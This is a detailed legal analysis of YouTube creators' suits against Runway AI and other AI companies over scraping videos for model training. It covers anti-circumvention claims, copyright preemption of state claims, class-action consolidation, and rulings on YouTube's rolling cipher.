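The fraud allegation is the weakest. When the YouTube creator David Millette sued Google over AI training in 2024, Google's *Defendants' Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (2024) explained that federal courts require a plaintiff alleging fraud to identify a misleading statement and explain who made it, when, and why it was misleading. Gardner instead points to the scraping and to Runway's failure to follow YouTube's terms, neither of which is a statement. He says that creators relied on YouTube's terms, not on anything Runway told them. Runway did describe its training data to TechCrunch, but the description was vague rather than clearly false, and creators could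 hardly have relied on it when they uploaded videos before then.

An unfair competition plaintiff must also have lost money or property. Gardner says only that he "suffered injury in fact". Google argued against Millette that a company's profit from someone's material does not show that the person lost anything, and cited several decisions about personal data. Gardner could answer that Runway deprived him of a licence fee. Reddit succeeded with a similar argument in its New York suit, where it could point to other AI companies that had paid for its content.

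YouTube's training setting would not give Gardner the same kind of evidence, because YouTube says it does not arrange payments between AI companies and creators who opt in. Gardner would need other proof that companies pay for videos like his, such as an offer he received or a deal another creator made.

Gardner also wants to use a California statute to sue a New York-based company on behalf of creators across the United States. He alleges that Runway does business in California and that a substantial part of the conduct occurred in the Los Angeles court's district, but he does not say which parts of the scraping or training took place there.

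### The unjust enrichment claim

Gardner's third claim is that Runway profited from creators' videos and should hand over the profits. He does not say which state's law governs the claim. Perplexity lists the elements under New York law: the defendant gained something, the gain came at the plaintiff's expense, and fairness requires the defendant to give it back.

Google argued against Millette that its terms of service already governed their relationship, and that a person with a contract generally cannot use unjust enrichment to get around it. Runway lacks this defence because Gardner has no such contract with Runway.

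The difficulty is that Gardner says Runway acted unjustly by violating "rights conferred by copyright law" and the creators' rights to "control, license, and use their works". He adopts his earlier allegations by reference, but the paragraphs specific to this claim do not mention circumvention. A lawyer for Runway could quote those paragraphs to show that this is really a copyright claim.

### The two-part test for preemption

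Section 301 of the Copyright Act prevents states from creating their own versions of copyright. To apply it, courts ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, and whether the state-law right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of the exclusive rights in section 106. Those exclusive rights are mainly the rights to copy a work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. If both answers are yes, federal law displaces the state claim.

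Runway easily meets the first step because videos are audiovisual works, which the Act expressly covers. The second usually depends on whether the state claim has an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove that an infringement claim would not require. That element must also make the claim different in kind from infringement. Having to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, for example, is not enough, because it narrows the claim without changing what it is about.

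Suppose a rival breaks into a novelist's study and photographs her manuscript. Section 301 would preempt a state-law claim based on the rival's profit from the copy, but a trespass claim would survive because it requires proof of the break-in and copyright does not protect her study. Gardner wants the court to treat circumvention, the breaking of a digital lock, like the break-in. Runway's best reply is that circumvention was merely how it made the copy.

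Leaving out an infringement claim does not protect Gardner from preemption. Perplexity cites decisions in which courts held state claims preempted even though the plaintiff had not sued for infringement. Preemption under section 301 does not depend on whether the plaintiff could file or win an infringement suit. Creators with unregistered videos could therefore lose their state claims to preemption and still be unable to sue under copyright law until they register.

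### What happened to Millette's suits

Millette was the first to bring similar claims over YouTube videos. He sued OpenAI and Google's parent company on 2 August 2024 and Nvidia on 14 August, according to Legaltech News' *Nvidia Slapped With Class Action by YouTube Creators* (2024). The Nvidia suit followed a 404 Media investigation into the company's scraping of YouTube for a video model. Millette originally claimed only unfair competition and unjust enrichment, the two state-law claims Gardner now makes.

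Google asked the court to dismiss both claims as preempted. It pointed out that Millette had listed whether the defendants "violated the copyrights" of creators as a question common to his class. It also relied on *Best Carpet Values*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that binds the court in Los Angeles. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted a state claim that Google's search app copied and recreated web pages, partly because the money the plaintiffs sought from Google matched what a copyright owner could recover for infringement. Runway could raise the same objection to Gardner's demand for its profits.

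Several trial judges in northern California had already ruled similarly in cases about AI training. In July 2024, one judge dismissed authors' unfair competition claims against OpenAI without letting them try again, as Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024) reports.

Millette later added claims of copyright infringement, and another creator, Ruslana Petryazhna, joined him. Neither defended the state claims. In February 2025 they filed *Plaintiffs' Statement of Non-Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Millette and Petryazhna, 2025) in the Google case. Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, then dismissed the state claims against OpenAI in the one-page *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Davila, 2025). The dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring those claims again. Davila did the same in the Google suit, according to *Judge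 Davila dismisses, without opposition, Millette's state law claims v. OpenAI, Google* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creators Drop AI-Training Copyright Suit Against Nvidia* (2025) reports the end of the Nvidia suit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *YouTube creator Petryazhna (of Millette suit) voluntarily dismisses suit v. Google* (2025) covers the outcomes of the other two suits.

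| Defendant | State claims | Rest of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dismissed with prejudice, 24 March 2025 | Infringement claim moved to Stein's court in New York |
| Google | Dismissed with prejudice, March 2025 | Dropped by 1 May 2025 |
| Nvidia | No ruling | Dropped without prejudice, 24 March 2025 |

Runway cannot cite these orders as rulings on preemption, because Davila granted the motions when nobody opposed them and did not discuss section 301. The lack of opposition does suggest that the creators' lawyers saw little chance of winning the argument, or thought the infringement claims more valuable. The claims also differ, since Millette's original state claims concerned copying and transcribing videos, whereas Gardner says Runway broke through a technological measure.

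### Rulings since Millette

Stein ruled on preemption in December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training models on its articles. To avoid preemption, Ziff Davis argued that its complaint was about OpenAI using the articles, not reproducing them. Stein rejected the distinction because a claim about the unauthorised use of copyrighted works is in substance a claim to enforce copyright.

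Gardner's unjust enrichment claim, as he wrote it, looks much the same. He could try to distinguish Stein's ruling by adding circumvention to the claim, but a July 2026 decision by another New York federal judge, Paul Engelmayer (MLex, 2026), makes that harder. Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity, alleging that they got past Google's anti-bot system. Engelmayer let the main section 1201 claims go ahead but dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted. According to Loeb & Loeb, he found that both dismissed claims were essentially about unauthorised copying and that circumvention did not make them different in kind.

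This is the strongest authority against Gardner's state claims because it directly answers the break-in argument. It does not bind California courts, and Engelmayer applied New York's common law of unfair competition, not California's statute.

A judge in northern California had reached the opposite result four months earlier. Reddit had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a California state court for scraping posts to train its models. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted the claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that she found extra elements in all of Reddit's claims, including unjust enrichment and all three kinds of unfair competition. On unjust enrichment, she relied on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, broken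 contractual limits on access and misrepresented its compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026).

Gardner can use the part about bypassing safeguards, but not much of the rest. Reddit sued over its own website and user agreement, and Thompson found that the agreement bound Anthropic. Reddit also alleged trespass on its computer systems and interference with its users' privacy. Gardner doesn't own YouTube's servers, and YouTube's contract with Runway isn't his. His interest is in the videos, and copyright protects that interest. Reddit also accused Anthropic of publicly promising to respect robots.txt and then ignoring it, and Gardner alleges no comparable promise by Runway.

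### The best case for the unfair competition claim

Gardner's best argument against preemption is to rely only on the "unlawful" part of California's statute. He would then have to prove a violation of section 1201(a), which means proving that YouTube had an access control and that Runway circumvented it. An infringement plaintiff need not prove either. Section 301 preempts state rights equivalent to those in section 106, which do not include a right to stop people from circumventing access controls.

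Gardner could even draw on Engelmayer's ruling. Engelmayer let Reddit's civil conspiracy claim proceed because the underlying wrong was the alleged violation of section 1201, and agreeing to circumvent a lock is different from infringing a copyright. Gardner's unlawful-practice claim also rests on section 1201, so he could argue that it is closer to the conspiracy claim than to the unfair competition claim, which Engelmayer rejected because he saw it as a complaint about copying.

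The argument is stronger if circumvention is unlawful even when it doesn't lead to infringement. Courts disagree about whether section 1201 requires a connection to infringement, known as an infringement nexus. If it does, Runway can argue that a section 1201 claim is partly about copying, which would make the state claim that borrows from it more like a copyright claim.

A judge could accept Gardner's argument, particularly in California after Thompson's decision. But Gardner would need to rewrite the claim, which mixes circumvention with complaints that Runway used videos without consent. He would also have to show that he lost money or property, and that could make preemption a problem again. If he says the property he lost is control over his videos, Runway will reply that copyright already protects that control.

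Even a successful rewrite would gain Gardner little. The unlawful-practice claim fails if the section 1201 claim fails, and if the section 1201 claim succeeds, section 1203 already lets a court award him damages and order Runway to stop.

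## The two New York suits against Runway and the refusal to dismiss

Gardner was one of three YouTube creators who sued Runway within ten days. AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc* dates the first suit to 18 February 2026, five days before Gardner's. The plaintiff was Ace Cam, the company behind the golf channel Random Golf Club. Businessing, a California company that runs the entertainer Ali Spagnola's channel, sued on 27 February. Both companies filed in federal court in New York, where Runway has its headquarters.

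All three plaintiffs rely on section 1201, but Ace Cam and Businessing say more than Gardner about how Runway got the files. In early November 2026, a New York judge refused to dismiss a suit that is almost certainly theirs. Gardner's own case may have moved to the same court by then.

### What Ace Cam and Businessing allege

*Ace Cam v. Runway AI tries to reframe the core question* gives the most detailed public account of Ace Cam's complaint, but it is a weak source because it was posted on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a blog of chatbot-written analysis. According to the post, Ace Cam alleges that Runway listed thousands of channels and more than 100,000 videos, then downloaded files with yt-dlp, a free program that saves videos from YouTube and other sites. Runway allegedly avoided blocking by using proxies and virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can replace to get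 a new internet address.

Businessing describes a similar method, accusing Runway of using a video-downloading program, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026). AI Law Wiki reports further allegations about changing internet addresses, virtual machines and cloud computing. It also reports that Businessing accuses Runway of taking more than 1,200 of Spagnola's videos, which cover comedy, music and fitness. Her channel has about 2.59 million subscribers.

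| | Ace Cam | Gardner | Businessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed (2026) | 18 February | 23 February | 27 February |
| Court | New York | Los Angeles | New York |
| Docket number | 1:26-cv-01362 | 2:26-cv-01941 | 1:26-cv-01655 |
| Plaintiff's channel | Random Golf Club | Not named | Ali Spagnola |
| YouTube's protections | Streaming-only delivery, limits on automated requests, blocking | Streaming-only access, unspecified download controls | Limits on download rates, blocking of internet addresses |
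| Runway's alleged method | yt-dlp, proxies, virtual machines | Unnamed downloading software | Downloading program, changing addresses, virtual machines |
| Claims | Section 1201 | Section 1201, unfair competition, unjust enrichment | Section 1201 |

The New York docket numbers come from the court. AI Law Wiki gives a different number for Ace Cam's suit and places Businessing's suit in Los Angeles, so the wiki's other details also need some caution.

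Naming yt-dlp helps Ace Cam because the program is open source. An expert needs no documents from Runway to read its code and test how it obtains a file from YouTube. Gardner refers only to "downloading software", which gives an expert no specific program to examine. Ace Cam would still have to prove that Runway used yt-dlp, which the former employee's quoted remarks do not establish.

Both New York plaintiffs also use the evidence about proxies, which Gardner left out. If YouTube blocks busy internet addresses and Runway kept switching addresses, the plaintiffs can identify both a protection and a way around it. Blocking also has an advantage over the rolling cipher as a basis for the claim, because a blocked visitor cannot watch the video either. Runway would therefore find it harder to argue that the block only prevents copying.

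An address block may not qualify as an access control, because an access control must require "information, or a process or a treatment" from whoever seeks access. An ordinary viewer does nothing to get past the block, since YouTube just turns some visitors away. Runway could compare itself to a customer who returns to a shop in a different coat after the owner has banned him. The creators could answer that YouTube's servers check each request before delivering a file, and that this check is the process. Neither the blog nor AI Law Wiki mentions the rolling cipher. If the plaintiffs left it out, they would depend heavily on the argument about the address block.

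Spagnola's figure of 1,200 videos gives Businessing a more specific claim than Gardner's. It is unclear how she arrived at the number, but she may have counted all the videos on her channel, since the crawler reportedly downloaded whole channels. Finding the videos in the dataset that The Atlantic made searchable would be better evidence.

### Weaknesses the three complaints share

The New York complaints have some of the same flaws as Gardner's. Ace Cam and Businessing both cite YouTube's terms of service alongside its technical protections, but the terms are not a technological measure. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Ace Cam also argues that creators relied on YouTube's rules when they uploaded, and it cites the setting for third-party AI training. Neither point shows that Runway bypassed a technological measure.

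Bloomberg Law reports that Businessing accuses Runway of bypassing measures that control both access to videos and copying. The copying allegation adds little unless Runway also dealt in circumvention tools. The record companies suing Uncharted Labs, which runs the AI music service Udio, likewise described the rolling cipher as controlling both access and copying.

If AI Law Wiki is right that Businessing accuses Runway of taking "millions" of videos, Businessing also overstates the scale of the downloading. The leaked spreadsheet supports a figure above 100,000, the figure Ace Cam uses. Gardner also overstates the scale by citing 15 million videos.

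According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, one passage in Ace Cam's complaint appears to say that Runway owns Snapchat. Snapchat belongs to Snap, which creators have also sued over YouTube videos, so the lawyers may have adapted a complaint against Snap and failed to change a reference. The error should not affect the outcome, but it suggests that these suits share a template, and allegations copied from a case against one company may not fit another.

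### Judge Kaplan's consolidation order

Both New York suits went to Judge Lewis Kaplan. On 11 March the plaintiffs submitted a draft order combining them, and Kaplan granted it in an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate Actions* (2026), filed on 27 March. He consolidated the suits for all purposes, including trial and appeal, because they arise from the same facts and he wanted to avoid duplicate discovery and inconsistent rulings. The combined case uses Ace Cam's docket number, 26-cv-01362.

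Kaplan also appointed Tom Kherkher and Gary Klinger as interim co-lead counsel, to act for the proposed class until the court decides whether to certify it. They alone choose which claims to bring and which creators to put forward as class representatives. They also run discovery and any settlement talks, and no other plaintiffs' lawyer may speak for them without their express permission. Kherkher also represents the creators in *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, another suit over YouTube videos.

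The order cancelled the existing deadlines and gave the plaintiffs 45 days to file a single consolidated complaint, which made it due around 11 May. That complaint replaces the two originals, so what Ace Cam and Businessing first alleged matters less than what Kherkher and Klinger kept or added.

Kaplan did not mention Gardner, but one paragraph could apply to his suit. Under it, a related suit filed in the district or transferred there joins the consolidated case within ten days unless someone objects. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ace Cam, Businessing suits v. Runway AI now consolidated* predicted that Gardner's suit would join the case this way. The court in Los Angeles would first have had to transfer it to New York.

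### Whether Gardner's case moved to New York

Gardner's case began before Judge Dolly Gee in Los Angeles and was still before her on 23 May, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). The blog's next two maps, *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) from 19 July and *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) from 31 August, list the case without a judge.

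A transfer would explain the missing name. The maps often give one judge's name for a group of cases, so the blog may have placed Gardner's suit with the two that Kaplan already had. The missing name probably doesn't mean that the case was waiting for a judge, because the blog marks such cases "Judge TBA" on the August map.

The links behind the maps also suggest that the case was transferred to another court. In May and July the blog linked Gardner's entry to the case's original record on CourtListener, a free database of court dockets, but in August it linked to a different record. CourtListener's record numbers rise roughly in order of creation. The new record's number falls between those of a suit on the May map and a suit that first appears on the July map, so CourtListener probably created it in late May or soon afterwards. A court that receives a transferred case opens its own docket,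 which would produce a second record. If Gee had only handed the case to a colleague in Los Angeles, it would not normally have needed a second record.

Runway would also have had good grounds to ask for a transfer. A federal court may send a case to another district for the convenience of parties and witnesses, and Runway's headquarters are in New York. Courts tend to favour the earlier of two overlapping suits, and Ace Cam sued before Gardner. The proposed classes look almost identical. Gardner's complaint covers creators whose videos Runway "accessed at the file level" by circumventing YouTube's protections, and Pascal's Chatbot Q&As describes Ace Cam's class in nearly the same terms.

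The most likely explanation is that Gee transferred the case to New York, but this is unconfirmed without a transfer order or an entry on the New York docket. CourtListener could have created a duplicate record. Law360's page for the case still lists it in Los Angeles before Gee, although a page tracking the old docket might not change after a transfer. AI Law Wiki states that Gardner's suit joined the other two, citing reports from March and April, but Chat GPT Is Eating the World still listed the case as before Gee in late May.

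### The refusal to dismiss

Law360 reported in early November 2026 that a New York federal judge had refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing Runway of scraping YouTube users' videos to train its AI system. The judge found the federal copyright allegations adequate "at this point". Law360's summary does not name the judge or the plaintiffs, but the suit is almost certainly the consolidated case before Kaplan, since his order was meant to combine all such suits in the district. If Gardner's case had moved by then, the ruling may cover it too.

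The summary also omits the exact date of the ruling, Runway's arguments and the judge's reasons, so it does not show how the judge answered each argument. If Runway disputed both that YouTube has an access control and that Runway circumvented it, the judge must have found both allegations plausible. But a judge usually decides only the arguments that the defendant raises, and Runway may have conceded a point for now in order to contest it later.

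One argument Runway could have borrowed from defendants in similar cases is that YouTube's protections control copying, not access. Udio argued this about the rolling cipher, but Judge Hellerstein rejected it at the motion-to-dismiss stage in his *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Hellerstein sits in the same court as Kaplan, but one trial judge's decision does not bind another. Hellerstein also left room to reconsider by inviting the parties to alert him when the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, decided Yout's case, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026).

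Runway could also have argued that the plaintiffs, who rely largely on the leaked spreadsheet and an anonymous source, do not know what it did. That argument suits a trial much better than a motion to dismiss. Ace Cam names a program, a way of avoiding blocks and a list of target channels. If the consolidated complaint kept those details, Runway would have had trouble calling it speculation.

Runway may also have disputed whether bypassing YouTube's protections injured the creators at all, since anyone could already watch these videos for free. In a parallel California case against ByteDance, the judge found that creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that the company circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The words "at least some" matter when a complaint lists several protections,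 because the plaintiff needs only one of them to be an access control that the defendant bypassed.

The New York result was unsurprising, since judges had already told Snap and Apple to face similar claims. Unlike those rulings, it concerns Runway itself, and therefore allegations that draw on the same leak as Gardner's.

### What the ruling means for Gardner

If Gardner's case is still in Los Angeles, he can cite the New York ruling as an example, but it does not bind a California court. Runway would point out that the New York plaintiffs had alleged more. A judge could accept that using yt-dlp and proxies could be circumvention without accepting that "downloading software" is enough. Gardner could amend his complaint to include the same details, since the New York filings are public and the underlying evidence comes from the same journalism.

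Gardner's lawyers would also have to explain why two courts should handle the same proposed class. Runway could ask the Los Angeles court to pause his case until the New York one ends. If Kaplan certified a nationwide class first and Gardner belonged to it, a judgment or settlement there would normally bind him unless he opted out.

If the case has moved to New York, the flaws in Gardner's complaint matter much less, because he would probably have joined the consolidated case and could benefit from Ace Cam's and Businessing's better allegations. But his lawyers, Tina Wolfson and Carter Greenbaum, would have lost control of strategy to Kherkher and Klinger. The consolidated complaint was due before the new CourtListener record appeared, so it may not name him as a plaintiff, in which case he would be an ordinary member of the proposed class unless co-lead counsel added him.

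Gardner's state claims might also be dropped. Neither New York plaintiff seems to have brought any, and Kaplan let co-lead counsel decide which claims to include. Gardner would lose little, because Engelmayer, a judge in the same court, dismissed similar claims in Reddit's suit as preempted.

A move to New York would also change which appeals court's decisions bind the judge, because a court that receives a transferred case generally follows its own circuit's interpretation of federal law. Ninth Circuit decisions on section 1201 would no longer be binding in Gardner's case, while a Second Circuit ruling in Yout's case would be. A ruling that YouTube's cipher controls only copying could hurt Gardner more in New York than in Los Angeles, although the creators would still have their argument about address blocking.

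### What happens next

Under the federal rules, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss has 14 days to answer the complaint unless the court sets another date. Runway must then admit or deny each allegation, or state that it lacks the knowledge to do either. It could hardly claim not to know whether it ran a crawler on YouTube. Runway has so far refused to discuss its training data in public, so its answer may be the first formal statement of its position.

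Discovery comes next, if it has not already begun. The most useful records for the plaintiffs would be the crawler's code, its download logs, and any internal messages about avoiding Google's blocks. The code could show whether Runway used yt-dlp, and the logs could show whether Spagnola is right about her 1,200 videos.

Runway cannot normally appeal a refusal to dismiss straight away. It could ask the judge for permission to appeal an important legal question early, or wait until the evidence is in and ask for judgment without a trial. If it waits, it could argue again that YouTube's protections do not control access, this time with evidence of how they work. The plaintiffs will need to ask the court to certify their class. The March order set no date for that request or for a trial.

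The parties could also settle. Kherkher and Klinger would negotiate for the New York plaintiffs, and a class settlement would need the court's approval. Unless Gardner's suit is consolidated with theirs, Runway could try to settle for less with his lawyers instead, because his complaint is weaker.

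## Whether YouTube's protection controls access or only copying

Anyone with a browser can watch a public YouTube video, so Runway can argue that YouTube's protections control only copying. If a court agrees, Gardner's main claim fails even if he can prove that Runway downloaded his whole channel.

Law360 reported that a New York judge has refused to dismiss a similar suit against Runway, but four rulings in other cases show in more detail how judges approach the question of whether YouTube's protection controls access. All four concern the rolling cipher, the changing code that a player must work out before YouTube sends it a video. Each judge ruled against the party that said the cipher does not control access, but none had yet seen evidence of how it works.

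| Case | Court and date | Alleged downloader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yout v. RIAA | Connecticut, 30 September 2022 | A service that saves videos for its users | Judge refused to declare the service lawful |
| Cordova v. Huneault | Northern California, 23 January 2026 | A YouTube commentary channel | Claim goes ahead |
| Sony Music v. Uncharted Labs (Udio) | New York, 15 April 2026 | An AI music company | Claim goes ahead |
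| UMG v. Suno | Massachusetts, 18 August 2026 | An AI music company | Record companies may add the claim |

### Yout v. RIAA

Yout runs a website where users paste in the address of an online video and save it as an audio or video file. In October 2019 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), a trade group for record companies, sent Google a notice accusing Yout of circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher. Google removed Yout from its search results, and Yout says it then lost subscribers and its PayPal account. A year later Yout sued the RIAA, asking the court to declare that its service did not violate section 1201.

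Because Yout sued first, it had to allege plausibly that YouTube had no access control or that Yout's software did not circumvent it, whereas a creator who sues an AI company only has to allege plausibly that YouTube has one. Underhill dismissed an early version of Yout's complaint and told Yout to describe the technology in more detail. He found the new version still vague about Yout's software and the cipher, although it explained at length how to download a video by hand with a browser's developer tools.

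Much of the ruling concerns the meaning of "controls access". Yout's lawyer took it to mean preventing access. Underhill used Merriam-Webster's definitions of control, a "restraining or directing influence", and access, the "freedom or ability to obtain or make use of something". He concluded that a measure can control access without preventing it. He considered it enough that YouTube restrains users from reaching the place where it stores the files and downloading them. He pointed out that the player page has buttons for playing a video but none for saving it.

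This part of the ruling would help Gardner more than anything in the later cases, because "streaming-only access" is nearly all he alleges. But the lack of a download button is weak evidence that YouTube controls access. Yout's own account of the signature value that a browser must work out before the video starts gave Underhill better support. He treated this step as the kind of "process" that the statutory definition requires.

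Underhill was less convincing about which part of the system protected the videos. He inferred that the signature value was a range of numbers in the file address, and that Yout got past the protection by changing those numbers. A range like this usually just specifies which part of a file the server should send. If that is all it did here, Underhill mistook a routine instruction for the cipher, and his finding that Yout circumvented it is much weaker.

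Yout also argued that anyone could do by hand what its software did. Underhill answered that ordinary viewers do not use YouTube this way and that Yout's method went through a "side door". He followed earlier decisions holding that a lock can be effective even when tools for defeating it are easy to find.

Finally, Yout argued that YouTube had already authorised everyone to access the files. Underhill rejected this because of *Corley*, a 2001 decision about DVDs by the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and Connecticut. Under *Corley*, someone who buys a DVD has permission to view the film but not to decrypt the disc. By the same reasoning, a creator who lets the public watch a video has not authorised anyone to bypass the cipher. Underhill dismissed the suit without letting Yout try again.

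### The Yout appeal

Yout appealed to the Second Circuit. According to TorrentFreak (2023), Yout argued in its opening brief that the dismissal was premature and compared its service to a video recorder. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), the digital rights group EFF supports reversing Underhill's ruling. The code-hosting site GitHub, which had once processed a takedown request against youtube-dl, the free program that Yout uses, and later reversed its decision, also filed a brief. In *Yout amicus* (2023), GitHub explains that it saw the case as a threat to software developers' right to innovate.

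The judges heard the appeal on 5 February 2024. According to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*, they questioned whether YouTube uses technological measures to protect copyrighted material at all, and one mentioned the case's "big stakes". Courthouse News reports that Yout again described its software as a "modern-day VCR".

The AI companies Suno and Uncharted Labs then filed *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), which formally supports neither party, though both companies have an obvious interest in the answer. The RIAA replied in November with *Appellee's Response to Brief of Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs* (2025). Yout later told the court that a Supreme Court ruling involving the internet provider Cox helped its case, and the RIAA disagreed, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling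 Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein ruled in the Udio case in April 2026, and there is no sign of a decision since.

A win for Yout would not necessarily help Runway. The Second Circuit could hold only that Underhill settled disputed facts too early and send the case back for evidence. The claims against Udio and Suno already depend on such evidence, so this would change little for AI companies. Runway needs the court to hold that a measure cannot control access if it lets every browser through. The creators would gain most if the court adopted Underhill's dictionary definition, which covers almost anything that steers viewers away from a file.

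### Cordova v. Huneault

Christopher Cordova runs the YouTube channel Denver Metro Audits. According to TechSpot, he accuses Jonathan Huneault, who created the Frauditor Troll Channel, of taking his footage with ripping tools, which save streamed videos as files. Law professor Eric Goldman writes in *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (2026), on his Technology and Marketing Law Blog, that Cordova asked YouTube to take the videos down, the defendants objected, and YouTube restored them. Cordova then accused the defendants of lying in their objections and of violating section 1201.

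The defendants say their videos are fair use. Cordova's footage made up 54, 62 and 81 per cent of the videos at issue, and one of the defendants had published a tutorial advising commentators to use less than half of anyone's video. These figures would matter a great deal in an infringement case, but the section 1201 claim is about how the defendants got the footage.

In Cordova's case, the defence said that nobody had used a ripping tool and that screen recording could explain the clips, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let the claim proceed because she found that Cordova had adequately alleged that YouTube's measures, including a cipher "designed to prevent unauthorized downloading", effectively control access to his videos.

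The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) criticised the decision in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law*, a guest post on Goldman's blog. According to him, DeMarchi accepted the restriction on downloading as a form of access control and thought it made no difference that anyone could watch the videos. He objects that the distinction between viewing and downloading is "doing a ton of work" and that she did not examine it. His objection is reasonable, because a measure that prevents unauthorised downloading sounds like a copy control, and someone who calls it an access control ought to explain why.

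DeMarchi found only that Cordova had adequately alleged that the cipher was an access control, so Huneault can still dispute how it works and whether he used a ripping tool. Slashdot wrongly reported the allegation as a finding. If Huneault recorded his screen, he has a good defence to circumvention, because YouTube's player would have processed the cipher in the normal way before the recording began.

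If Gardner's case is still in Los Angeles, DeMarchi's ruling is the most useful of the four for him to cite, because she and the Los Angeles judge must both follow Ninth Circuit precedent. But Gardner has not alleged anything as specific as Cordova did, who described the cipher and explained that ripping tools "retrieve and decrypt the obfuscated streaming URLs".

### Sony Music v. Uncharted Labs

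The record companies suing Uncharted Labs accuse it of using yt-dlp to copy recordings from YouTube and training its Udio music generator on them. Uncharted asked Judge Hellerstein to dismiss the section 1201 claim, arguing that the record companies had described a control on copying rather than access. They answered that YouTube's cipher controls both, and compared it to the encryption on DVDs. Courts have treated DVD encryption as an access control even though anyone who buys a disc may watch it on a licensed player.

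Udio replied that YouTube's measures work differently from those on a DVD. Hellerstein did not decide whether this was true or whether it mattered. He wrote that the complaint lacked enough detail about how the measures work for him to classify them. He held that the record companies had plausibly alleged measures that "regulate access" to YouTube's content, and that Udio could renew its argument once there was a factual record.

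The lack of detail in the complaint therefore worked in the plaintiffs' favour. Plaintiffs have to allege an access control, and these plaintiffs had named both the cipher and the program that allegedly got past it. They left out the engineering, which a judge can hardly expect from a complaint. Gardner could use the ruling to argue that he need not explain how YouTube's system works, but it helps him less with his failure to name any part of that system.

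In his six-page opinion, Hellerstein did not say which side had the better interpretation of the statute. AI companies can learn from it that they will probably have to go through discovery, but not whether they will win afterwards.

### UMG v. Suno

Saylor examined the legal argument in more detail in August, when he decided whether the record companies could add a section 1201 claim against Suno. He noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit, the appeals court above him, had interpreted the ban on circumventing access controls, so he looked at how other courts had applied it to DVDs, printers, computer games and passwords.

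Suno called YouTube "the paradigmatic online platform" whose content people can reach without circumventing anything. Suno relied mainly on *Lexmark*, a 2004 case about printer cartridges. Lexmark's printers exchanged a code with each cartridge to confirm that Lexmark had made it, and a rival sold chips that imitated the code. Lexmark claimed that the exchange controlled access to the software inside the printer. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory. The court compared Lexmark's claim to saying that a lock on the back door controls access to a house when the front door has no lock.

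The Ninth Circuit followed this reasoning in a case about the online game World of Warcraft. The game's maker used software to police players connected to its servers. That software did not control access to the game's code or to its individual images and sounds, because buyers could reach those on their own computers without connecting.

Saylor accepted the principle but found that it did not fit the allegations against Suno. Nobody had suggested that people could easily reach the recordings on YouTube without using its player. If the player has to get through the cipher to find the file, then viewers have to get through it too, though they do not notice because the player does it for them.

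Saylor found the DVD cases closer. VidAngel, a video company, had used unlicensed software to decrypt and copy films on discs, and argued that it could have decrypted the same discs on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit held that having one authorised way to watch a film did not entitle VidAngel to decrypt it another way. Suno argued that DVD encryption, unlike YouTube's cipher, keeps people out. Saylor replied that the encryption would still control access if the studios gave away a free licensed player with every disc. As the record companies describe it, YouTube's player is like that free player.

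This is the best answer any of the four judges gave to the argument that a protection that lets everyone in does not control access. But the complaint did not explain how playback works, so his answer depends on an inference that the player must unscramble the file address.

### The argument that the cipher only controls copying

Defendants' best argument rests on the word "work". Section 1201(a) protects access to a work, and the Copyright Act distinguishes a work from a copy, which is a physical object that holds the work. Someone who watches a YouTube video from beginning to end has seen and heard the whole work. YouTube has withheld only a lasting copy, and a measure that withholds copies is a copy control. *Corley* supports this, since the Second Circuit described copy controls as technologies "designed to permit access to a work but prevent copying of the work", which is a fair description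 of YouTube.

Plaintiffs who sue over YouTube's cipher often describe it as a protection against copying. The RIAA told Google in its notices that the cipher protects music "from unauthorized copying/downloading". The record companies suing Suno allege that the cipher's purpose is to prevent or inhibit downloading, copying or distribution. These descriptions are awkward for the plaintiffs but don't defeat their claims, because the statutory test is how a measure works in ordinary operation, and a measure designed to stop copying may also control access.

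Apple has similarly argued that the creators suing it chose the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

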